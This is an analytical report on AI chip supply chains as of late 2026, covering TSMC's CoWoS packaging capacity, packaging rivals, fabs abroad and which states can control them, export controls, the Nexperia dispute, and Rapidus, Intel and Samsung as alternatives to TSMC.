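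1. A fab makes interposers on a silicon wafer. Each one has several layers of fine wiring on top and vertical connections running down through the silicon.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and finished HBM stacks on the interposers and join them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. The packaging plant fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the vertical connections show, adds larger bumps there and cuts the wafer into units.
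4. It solders each unit to a substrate, a small circuit board of copper and plastic that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary server board.
5. It tests the finished package. A failure here can waste the processor and all of its memory.

Interposers are custom parts. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that each design depends on the size, number, position and power draw of the dies. A newer version, CoWoS-L, replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in resin, so manufacturers don't have to make one very large, flawless interposer.

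### Why large packages warp

Silicon barely expands when heated, while the substrate under it expands several times as much. Solder sets at a high temperature, and as the package cools the substrate shrinks more than the silicon. The mismatch at the edge is

difference in expansion rate × temperature change × distance from the centre.

Packaging engineers measure size in reticles, the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (26 by 33 mm). A square interposer of five reticles is about 66 mm wide. If the two materials differ by 10 parts per million per degree and the package cools by 200 degrees, the edges end up

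0.00001 × 200 × 33 mm ≈ 0.07 mm

out of line, which is more than half the usual distance between one bump and the next. The solder holds the layers together, so the package bends instead. Bumps near the corners can then crack or fail to connect, and each time the chip heats up in use it strains them again. For a given curvature the bow grows with the area, so a package of 14 reticles would bow almost three times as far as one of five.

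TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company was making five-reticle packages, which he believed nobody else could do, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. He said TSMC was working towards nine reticles and then 14. UDN reports that the current packages are 5.5 reticles in size, with a yield above 98 percent. TSMC plans the 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks.

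### The shortage since 2023

Few products needed TSMC's CoWoS packaging before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the company had few lines for it when orders for AI chips jumped. According to CNAS, packaging was a binding constraint on AI chip production in 2023. TSMC has expanded capacity quickly since then. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a plan to go from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites a lower figure for 2026, from TrendForce.

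| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 15,000 | Rough industry estimates |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Rough industry estimates |
| End of 2025 | about 75,000 | Rough industry estimates |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | China Times, in Asianet Newsable |
| 2027 | 200,000 | China Times, in Asianet Newsable |
| 2027 | 227,000 | TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware |
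| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

The two figures for 2026 may both be right. If capacity rose steadily from 75,000 to 130,000 during the year, the average would be about 103,000, close to TrendForce's number.

Demand will probably absorb the new lines. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity grew from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers over the year, it would average about 179,000.

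Wafer use per package also rises faster than package area. A round wafer holds about 12 square interposers that are each five reticles in area, but only three of 14 reticles. If every customer moved to the largest size, doubling the number of wafers between 2026 and 2028 would provide only about 40 percent more packaged area. Panel-level packaging is attractive mainly because it reduces this waste by using large rectangular sheets. A common panel of 510 by 515 mm has 3.7 times the area of a wafer but holds 16 of the largest packages, more than five times as many.

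### Do shortages move from step to step?

People in the industry often say that the AI chip shortage moves around. The reason is simple arithmetic. If C(j) is the number of chips that step j can handle in a year, total output is

min over j of C(j).

Suppose there are enough wafers for 20 million chips, enough memory for 18 million and enough packaging for 15 million. Doubling the packaging raises output by only a fifth, because memory then becomes the limit.

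Packaging held back chip production in 2023. CNAS reports that the most common constraint on building AI computing capacity was electricity for data centres in 2024 and 2025, then shifted to wafers and memory in 2026. By then, SemiAnalysis was describing CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing".

But TSMC said in October 2025 that wafers and packaging were both very tight, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. A lack of CoWoS capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million. In July 2026, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In October TSMC was reportedly considering price rises of 10 to 20 percent.

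So shortages move from step to step, but they also come back, and several can exist at once when demand rises faster than every step can expand. Testing may be the next shortage. Wei said in July that testers were short too. Compared with the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

### ASE, Amkor and Intel

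ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, two of the largest contract chip packagers, are taking on some of the work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. DIGITIMES expects demand for their CoWoS-like packaging to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. By the end of that year, ASE could handle 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000. Most of the growth comes from two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, rather than from AI chips. TSMC will still package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES expects in 2027. That share gives a concentration index of about 7,400, not far below Akimitsu's 8,100.

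Intel is the more serious rival for AI chips. Its method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using an interposer. A version called EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to adopt EMIB-T for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. Taiwanese analysts put EMIB-T capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

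Wei says he welcomes EMIB-T, because every package Intel completes lets TSMC sell another processor wafer. In October he also hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T if Intel could not deliver enough. That makes trying Intel less risky, but it could also bring those customers back to TSMC.

Panel-level packaging is further behind for AI chips. Powertech of Taiwan is due to start using panels for AMD's Venice in the second half of 2027. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it is developing its own version, CoPoS, to hold down costs. In July, Wei had said the cheaper alternative to CoWoS needed about another year.

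These changes spread the work among firms more than among states. Based on forecasts for TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel, TSMC would have a little over 70 percent of the four firms' combined capacity at the end of 2027, but TSMC and ASE, both Taiwanese, would still have almost 90 percent between them.

### Plants outside Taiwan

More packaging is coming outside Taiwan, but few of the plants can yet do the whole job for a leading AI chip.

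| Location | Firm | Start | Leading AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Amkor | 2028 | Yes, with CoWoS-compatible packaging |
| Arizona | TSMC | 2029 | Yes |
| Malta, New York | GlobalFoundries | First half of 2028 | Makes interposers only |
| Rio Rancho, New Mexico | Intel | Open since 2024 | Can do so with EMIB |
| Incheon, South Korea | Amkor | Open | Some work on AI chips |
| Cheonan, South Korea | Samsung | Open, expanding | Mainly HBM |
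| Penang, Malaysia | Intel | Nearly complete in late 2025 | Planned for Intel's advanced packaging |
| Chitose, Japan | Rapidus | Trial line planned for 2026 | Not yet |

Arizona matters most because TSMC already makes AI processors there. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported in July that the first of these chips still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. Freight is a small expense for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, although TecnoAndroid calls the detour long and costly. The bigger problem is that the United States still depends on Taiwan. If Taiwan stopped packaging these chips, or a blockade cut off the island, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers but Nvidia could not turn them into working products. Moving fabrication to Arizona without packaging therefore leaves Taiwan with almost as much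 leverage over these chips as before.

The round trip should start to end in 2028. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, citing The Register, gives 2028 for Amkor's American site and 2029 for TSMC's. Chen (2026) reported in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that the two companies signed in June 2026 a ten-year agreement on packaging in Arizona. A month later, TSMC added more packaging plants to its Arizona plans but gave no dates for them.

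The change could be slower than those dates suggest because packaging in Arizona has to grow about as fast as wafer production. An Arizona wafer with 28 good processor dies is enough for 14 two-die packages, which at five reticles each need slightly more than one CoWoS wafer. The American interposers may also suit only some chips. Tom's Hardware links the GlobalFoundries contract to CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer, whereas DIGITIMES expects 54.6 percent of high-end AI chips in 2027 to use CoWoS-L. Customers who want a fully American package sooner could go to Intel, but would have to redesign the package for EMIB.

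### Chinese packaging firms

China is much closer to independence in packaging than in lithography. An interposer's wiring is many times coarser than a processor's, so a fab can print it on old machines. China also has large packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian. The smaller SJ Semiconductor specialises in joining dies on interposers.

Huawei's output is the best evidence that Chinese packaging works. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. TSMC could not legally have packaged them, so Chinese firms almost certainly did. Those firms' yields are unknown, and Ascend packages are smaller and simpler than TSMC's largest.

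The volumes China needs also look achievable. If 30 Ascend 950 packages fit on a wafer, Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 would take about 4,000 wafers a month. To become a large exporter, China would need 20 million chips a year, which would take 56,000 wafers a month. TSMC went from about 15,000 wafers a month in 2023 to more than 56,000 in 2025. Even if Chinese firms took twice as long, they would probably be ready before China had enough HBM or processor dies to fill the packages.

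A coalition could slow Chinese packaging plants by withholding equipment, since they still buy many of their best grinding and bonding machines abroad. But China already packages AI chips in volume, so a coalition can no longer use packaging to cut it off from them entirely.

### Build-up film and glass cloth

The substrate depends on two Japanese products. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the build-up film, the plastic that insulates the substrate's copper layers from each other. Nitto Boseki makes most of the low-expansion glass cloth, which stiffens the core and reduces warping because it shrinks less than ordinary glass cloth as it cools.

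The film and low-expansion cloth used in substrates could both become scarce as packages grow. A substrate has to be larger than the interposer on it, and big AI chips also tend to need more layers, so each package uses much more film than its predecessor. Low-expansion cloth was already in short supply by early 2026. EMIB would not relieve this shortage, because it still uses an organic substrate and moves more of the difficult manufacturing into it.

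Chipmakers struggled to get substrates in 2021 and 2022, but substrate makers added capacity and the market was oversupplied by 2023. Ajinomoto kept its hold on the film throughout, so even after the shortage ended, Japan could have stopped most of the world's advanced substrate production by withholding it.

For China, the film is therefore a harder problem than the assembly work. But it may be easier to replace than an EUV machine, since Chinese companies are developing substitutes and Huawei might accept a worse film, just as it accepts poor yields from SMIC. Film is also much easier to buy through intermediaries than an EUV machine.

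### How to tell a shortage from a chokepoint

In a shortage, several firms know how to do the work and lack only capacity, so spending can end it within a few years. A chokepoint persists even when customers offer a great deal of money, because other firms cannot reproduce what the supplier does. Either can cause high prices and long queues, but new suppliers succeeding once prices are high is evidence of a shortage, and their failure is evidence of a chokepoint.

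The chokepoint in advanced packaging is starting to ease. TSMC's packaging capacity has grown almost ninefold in three years. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports waits of seven to nine months for equipment, while a new fab takes two to four years to build. Packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together get only 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's 2026 investment budget, at most about $13 billion. Intel, ASE and Amkor are all winning work that TSMC cannot take on. In EUV lithography, by contrast, ASML still has no competitor.

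TSMC may remain the only maker of the largest and most difficult packages for longer, because warping gets worse with size and its rivals have yet to match five reticles in production. That would help TSMC keep Nvidia as a customer, but it would do much less to help a coalition deny chips to others, because a buyer without access to TSMC can use several smaller packages instead of one large one.

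Taiwan's leverage from packaging is therefore strongest while capacity is short and the American plants are unfinished, probably until 2028 or 2029. Until then, a government that wants large numbers of leading AI chips has to stay on good terms with Taiwan, even if the wafers are made elsewhere.

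## New TSMC and Samsung plants abroad, and which state controls them

TSMC and Samsung are building fabs abroad. How much these fabs weaken Taiwan's position depends on how many wafers they make and which government can control them. A fab abroad is subject to its host country's laws, but its owner's home country and the United States can often restrict it too.

### The plants in late 2026

| Fab | Process | Wafers a month | Volume production | Direct subsidy |
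|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona 1 | 4 nm | about 20,000 | Since late 2024 | Up to $6.6 billion for the first three fabs |
| TSMC Arizona 2 | 3 nm | about 30,000 | Third quarter of 2027 | As above |
| TSMC Arizona 3 | 2 nm class | Not announced | Perhaps mid-2028 | As above |
| TSMC Kumamoto 1 | 12–28 nm | 55,000 planned | Since late 2024 | Up to ¥476 billion |
| TSMC Kumamoto 2 | 3 nm | Not announced | 2028 | Up to ¥732 billion, for an earlier plan |
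| TSMC Dresden | 12–28 nm | 40,000 planned | About the end of 2027 | About €5 billion |
| Samsung Taylor 1 | 2 nm | Not announced | 2027 | Up to $4.745 billion for Samsung's Texas sites |
| Samsung Taylor 2 | 2 nm | Not announced | 2030 | As above |

The Arizona figures come from TSMC's announcements of 20,000 wafers a month for the first fab and 600,000 a year for the first two together. TSMC has finished building the second fab and is installing its machines, slightly ahead of schedule, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. TSMC had delayed this fab from 2026 to 2028, then brought it forward because of demand for AI chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) describes it as a 2 nm fab, but TSMC counts it among its new 3 nm fabs.

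Machines should reach TSMC's third Arizona fab in September 2027, and workers have begun preparing the site of a fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). If the third fab takes as long as the second to go from installing machines to volume production, it will reach volume production around the middle of 2028.

In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Chief executive C.C. Wei said the increase would probably pay for at least four more plants, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule. TSMC is also considering a second American site, in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that the site would make 2 nm chips from 2031, about three years after TSMC begins volume production of its next node, A14. Tom's Hardware estimates that capacity for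 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion, so the $22.6 billion Texas budget would pay for roughly 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month.

Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, is about two years late. In September, Farooqui's *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (2026) reported that production had begun, but Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) and other November reports describe only a trial run in December. The fab's main known customer is Tesla, which has a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip. The second fab will be about one and a half times as large (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*). AMD and Nvidia have reportedly ordered base dies for high-bandwidth memory from it (World Journal, *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*), so it may make parts for memory stacks rather than processors.

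The second Kumamoto fab is the only one of the plants in Japan and Germany that will be able to make leading AI chips. TSMC first planned it for 6 nm chips by the end of 2027 and has since switched to 3 nm. TSMC will invest in phases, provided the Japanese government supports the project, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*. The Dresden fab will serve carmakers and other industrial customers. Xataka's *De las dos opciones que TSMC maneja para abrir su nuevo campus* puts the fab's cost at just over €10 billion. TSMC owns 70 percent, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10 percent each.

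### Subsidies, tariffs and the 40 percent target

The largest American subsidy is a tax credit that refunds 35 percent of qualifying investment in projects that start construction by the end of 2026. If all the spending on a $30 billion fab qualified, the credit would be worth $10.5 billion, more than all the grants for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs. Higher running costs abroad do little to deter construction there. TSMC expects its foreign fabs eventually to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points, from a margin that was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

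The United States bars companies that take its grants from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Japan requires chipmakers it subsidises to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output when chips are scarce.

Washington also uses tariffs. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempting those for American data centres, and said broader chip tariffs might follow. In a trade agreement the same month, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to give them $250 billion in credit, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

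The agreement ties relief from chip tariffs to American production. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import 2.5 times the fab's planned output without paying them. Once the fab is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its output. A company that used its whole allowance would then make

1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40 percent

of its American supply in the United States. The Trump administration's target is also 40 percent: it wants domestic plants to meet that share of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. Because the allowance shrinks when a fab opens, TSMC also has a reason to keep starting new ones.

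Taiwan's government said in February that moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States was impossible. The American target requires less. North American customers bring in about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so meeting 40 percent of their demand would take roughly 30 percent of TSMC's output.

### How much production will leave Taiwan

TSMC does not publish its capacity by node and country, so any estimate has to mix announced figures with assumptions. The one below counts processes of the 5 nm class and better. Let m be TSMC's share of the world's leading-edge capacity, and let a be the share of TSMC's own leading-edge capacity that is abroad. TSMC's competitors at the leading edge have no such fabs in Taiwan, so

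share outside Taiwan = m × a + (1 − m).

| End of year | TSMC in Taiwan (wafers a month) | Arizona | Kumamoto | Share of TSMC's capacity abroad | World share outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 350,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 5% | 15% |
| 2028 | 480,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 13% | 21–26% |
| 2030 | 580,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 17% | 25–34% |

The figures for Taiwan and Kumamoto are rough assumptions. The Arizona estimate for the end of 2028 is based on the assumption that the first two fabs are running at full capacity and the third has just started. The 2030 estimate is based on the assumption that TSMC has completed what it calls a Gigafab cluster, which produces at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The low end of each range keeps TSMC's world share at 90 percent. The high end lowers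 it to 85 percent in 2028 and 80 percent in 2030, in case Samsung and Intel grow faster.

TSMC is working on 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 30 percent of its new plants are outside Taiwan. But some of them will do packaging or make older chips.

TSMC expects about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and better to be in Arizona once the site is complete, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is well above the 17 percent in the table, partly because it leaves out TSMC's many older 5 nm and 3 nm lines in Taiwan. When an analyst asked in January 2026 for a date, Wei didn't give one and said that most of the new capacity was in Taiwan.

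In an independent 2024 forecast, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, predicted a bigger shift, with the United States having 28 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nm by 2032 and Taiwan 47 percent. Their definition includes 7 nm chips, which lowers Taiwan's share. They made the forecast before Intel cancelled its German fab and delayed its Ohio one, so it probably overstates how much production will leave Taiwan.

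The American target looks out of reach by January 2029. On these assumptions, Arizona would have about 11 percent of TSMC's leading-edge capacity at the end of 2028, but would need roughly 30 percent to meet the target.

### Host, home and third-state control

The host country has the most direct power over a plant. It can tax, inspect or seize the plant, or stop its products from leaving. To run a seized plant, though, a government would also need the process recipes, engineers who can find the cause of a fault, and a steady supply of chemicals and spare parts. TSMC keeps much of the necessary knowledge to itself. Elon Musk's companies are planning a fab in Texas called Terafab, and Wei said in October that TSMC would share such a fab only if TSMC ran it.

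A seized fab would also lose access to TSMC's next processes, which TSMC develops mainly in Taiwan. TSMC says a new node takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production. A fab stuck at 2 nm would fall behind gradually from 2028, because A14 chips should use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. It could still make very good AI chips, provided its engineers stayed.

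The home country's main power is to keep technology from leaving. Taiwan reviews large foreign investments by its chipmakers and has long kept TSMC's newest process at home. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described a stricter rule, known as N-2, that would require a fab abroad to be at least two generations behind the best one in Taiwan, up from one generation under the existing practice.

TSMC's schedule would break a strict version of that rule. The second Arizona fab will start making 3 nm chips in 2027, when Taiwan's best process in volume production will be 2 nm, only one generation ahead. The third could start 2 nm production in 2028, the year the A14 process arrives. Both fabs would comply only if officials counted A16, an improved version of 2 nm, as a separate generation. Taiwan's government has also approved TSMC's new production plan, which Focus Taiwan reported together with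 Kumamoto's switch to 3 nm. So Taiwan has a veto but seems to be using it to keep a lead of a year or two rather than to stop TSMC from expanding abroad.

A third country can have power over a plant even if it neither hosts the plant nor is home to its owner. The main example is the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. It requires an American licence for a foreign-made chip if two conditions hold:

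1. The chip is a direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
2. The chip is going to a country, company or use that the rule restricts.

The first condition holds for practically every advanced fab, because they all use American equipment. In 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei, which provided more than a tenth of TSMC's revenue. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped shipping in September, although the chips came from Taiwan and no Taiwanese law required it to stop. The rule depends on companies knowing who their customers are, and Huawei later evaded it and obtained dies from TSMC.

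### The Korean memory plants in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. For these plants China is the host, South Korea is the home country, and the United States is the third state.

In October 2022 the United States restricted the supply of chipmaking equipment to advanced memory fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. It first gave the two Korean companies temporary exemptions, then in 2023 open-ended permission to bring in equipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades. It then approved shipments for 2026, which left the companies dependent on yearly permits.

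The United States could thus decide how these plants developed without owning or hosting them. South Korea lobbied for the exemptions but could not grant them, and China could not supply equivalent machines. But American control was slow and incomplete because it worked through future deliveries of tools and parts, while China could have stopped the plants' exports in a day. The United States also had reason not to close the plants, since they supply a large share of the world's memory.

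### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, many of them for cars. It makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70 percent of its chips in China, mainly at its own plant in Dongguan.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to let its economy minister block decisions made by the chipmaker Nexperia. It feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended him and placed almost all of the Nexperia shares held by its Chinese owner, Wingtech, under an administrator. By then China had banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. In late October Nexperia's Dutch managers stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

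China relaxed its ban in November after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in place, and the company remained divided between its Dutch management and its Chinese unit.

The United States was also involved in this dispute. Wingtech was already on an American trade blacklist, and the day before the Dutch order, the US government extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. It later suspended that extension for a year.

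Wingtech owned Nexperia but still lost control of it in the Netherlands, and the Dutch order had little force at Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, China. Each government could control the operations on its own territory, but neither could maintain the previous supply of finished chips without the other. The same could happen if Washington seized TSMC's Arizona fab while the fab still relied on packaging in Taiwan.

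The comparison is limited because Nexperia's chips are cheap and use old technology. Its Chinese unit could look for other wafers in China, but a fab cut off from TSMC could not find another supplier of TSMC's process.

### What the plants change for a coalition

The Arizona fabs do little to change who can deny chips to outsiders. If Taiwan still has two-thirds to three-quarters of leading-edge capacity in 2030, no coalition can cut off the world's supply of advanced wafers unless TSMC restricts sales from its Taiwanese fabs. The Foreign Direct Product Rule already lets Washington require this, as it did with Huawei, though the rule is easier to enforce with Taipei's help.

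Supply is a different matter. At 28 good processor dies per wafer and two dies per chip, the 60,000 wafers a month assumed for Arizona at the end of 2028 could make

60,000 × 12 × 28 / 2 ≈ 10 million AI chips a year.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Arizona could therefore sustain a large AI industry if war or a blockade cut off Taiwan, provided it had enough memory and packaging and that phone makers and other customers gave up their wafers. This is the best argument that Taiwan will become less necessary, and it starts to apply around 2028 or 2029. Production would still be far below likely demand by then. Ten million chips with the average power of Nvidia's 2026 range would equal about 40 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

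Once TSMC's second Kumamoto fab makes 3 nm chips, any agreement among host countries to cut off leading-edge wafers will need Japan as well as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The minimum coalition for denial will stay the same because it depends on EUV machines, and the six states needed for a secure supply already include Japan. They also include Germany, where a fab making 12 nm chips for cars gives the country no new power over AI chips. TSMC's foreign fabs would add a new member only if the company built a leading-edge plant in a country with no other essential role, and none of its announced sites would do that.

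The case for leaving the list unchanged therefore looks strongest until at least 2030. Taiwan has most of the capacity, most of the new plants and the research behind each new node. It can slow the transfer of that research, even if it can't stop the United States from controlling plants on American soil. Wei says Arizona's defect rates are almost as low as Taiwan's, which shows that TSMC can transfer an established process, but not that Arizona could develop the next one.

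Taiwan's willingness to cooperate may matter more than its technical position. The Stimson Center argues that joint investment could give the United States a stronger interest in defending the island, but that American pressure to move production has made Taiwanese people trust Washington less. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan has endorsed the principles of Pax Silica without signing it. If Taipei came to believe that the Arizona fabs were meant to replace Taiwan's, it could enforce the N-2 rule strictly. The clearest sign that Taiwan was becoming dispensable would be TSMC starting a new node in Arizona and Taiwan at the same time, with Arizona engineers able to develop the next node.

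## Rapidus, Intel and Samsung as alternatives to TSMC

TSMC's fabs abroad spread its production without giving customers another supplier. A rival that matched TSMC's process would weaken Taiwan's position much more. Samsung and Intel already make chips at the leading edge, though few outside customers use their newest processes. The Japanese company Rapidus is trying to reach the leading edge with no earlier chip production to build on.

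### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million). Japan's logic chipmakers had stopped at around 40 nm, so Rapidus took its process from IBM, which had shown a 2 nm chip in 2021 but no longer had fabs. About ten IBM engineers work at the Rapidus plant in Chitose, Hokkaido, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. The pilot line opened in April 2025 and produced its first working 2 nm transistors that July.

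Rapidus also plans to process every wafer individually, whereas most fabs do some steps, such as cleaning and heating, on many wafers at once. Jacobs explains in *Japan wants back into the chip race* that engineers can then measure one wafer and adjust the settings for the next, which should expose faults sooner. Wafers would also spend less time waiting, and Rapidus hopes some customers will pay extra for speed. But single-wafer tools usually handle fewer wafers an hour, and nobody has shown that the method is profitable at high volume.

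A company that can make a working transistor may still be far from making a working chip. Chipmakers usually test a new process on SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, because its repeated cells let engineers pinpoint faults. Each cell has six transistors, so a test array of 256 million cells needs about 1.5 billion of them. Rapidus missed its goal of producing working SRAM by summer 2026 and had contamination in its cleanroom, according to a Bloomberg report described by Shilov (2026) in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. Rapidus therefore has no meaningful yield to compare with other chipmakers' yields.

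In December 2026 Rapidus postponed the chips that matter most for AI. It still plans to make some 2 nm chips in the year ending March 2028, but others will wait until the following year or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, relaying the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says the early chips are a standard version for cars and robots, made in small volumes, and the later ones are high-performance AI chips. The delay concerns the process design kit, the rules and models that designers use to check whether a fab can make their chip. Rapidus blames rising demands from customers. That may be true, but the SRAM trouble suggests the process isn't ready either.

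Rapidus said in February 2026 that it was talking to more than 60 potential customers. By July none had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October Rapidus announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips, but an investment director quoted in *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Khaleej Times, 2026) said the biggest question was still "who will actually fill the fab".

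Most of Rapidus's money comes from the state. Japan's industry ministry has committed about ¥3 trillion ($19 billion), according to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026). By June 2026 Rapidus had raised ¥425 billion in capital, as Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reported, and ¥250 billion of that came from the government. Other shareholders had put in about ¥175 billion, about a seventeenth of what the ministry has committed. Three large banks plan to lend around ¥2 trillion, but Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* reports that the ministry will guarantee about 80 percent, leaving the banks with about ¥400 billion at risk.

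Rapidus (2026) lists Canon, Fujifilm and Sony, which know the chip industry well, among its investors. Their small stakes suggest that they invested more to keep Rapidus as an option than because they expect a profit. Rapidus expects to need ¥7 trillion in all, up from an earlier estimate of roughly ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

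### Intel

Intel has decades of manufacturing experience and large orders from its own processor business, but it lacks outside customers. It makes laptop processors in Arizona on 18A, its newest process in volume production, which is in the 2 nm class.

On 18 November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief later said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that entered trial production in June, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Intel has not disclosed the customer or the size of the order. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that the customer may not be new, because trade publications reported in October 2025 that Intel was making an AI chip for Microsoft on 18A or 18A-P. Tan also said 18A yields were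 roughly 70 percent, up from what he called "horrible" levels when he took over in March 2025.

Intel's next process, 14A, is the more serious bid for outside business. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might abandon 14A if no large customer signed up. A year later it brought the schedule forward, with trial production of its own chips planned for the second half of 2027 and volume production for 2028, as Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* reported. Pravda.ru's *Nvidia и Apple присматриваются* names Tesla as the first confirmed 14A customer, for the planned Terafab plant, but the account is second-hand and gives no volumes.

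The US government took a 10 percent stake in Intel in August 2025, using grants it had already promised. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling the fabs. Nvidia then invested $5 billion in Intel, though it had sold a quarter of those shares by the end of September 2026. The government's stake makes it less likely to let Intel's fabs close, but doesn't give chip designers a technical reason to use them.

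### Samsung

Of the three companies, Samsung has come closest to being an alternative to TSMC. It began mass-producing 2 nm chips in 2025, starting with a processor for its own phones. Its yield rose from about 30 percent in mid-2025 to nearly 60 percent in September 2026, according to 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*. If defects fall at random, the average number per chip fell by more than half. PhoneArena's *Reality check* credits part of the progress to orders for bitcoin-mining chips from the Chinese firms Canaan and MicroBT, which gave Samsung wafers to learn from.

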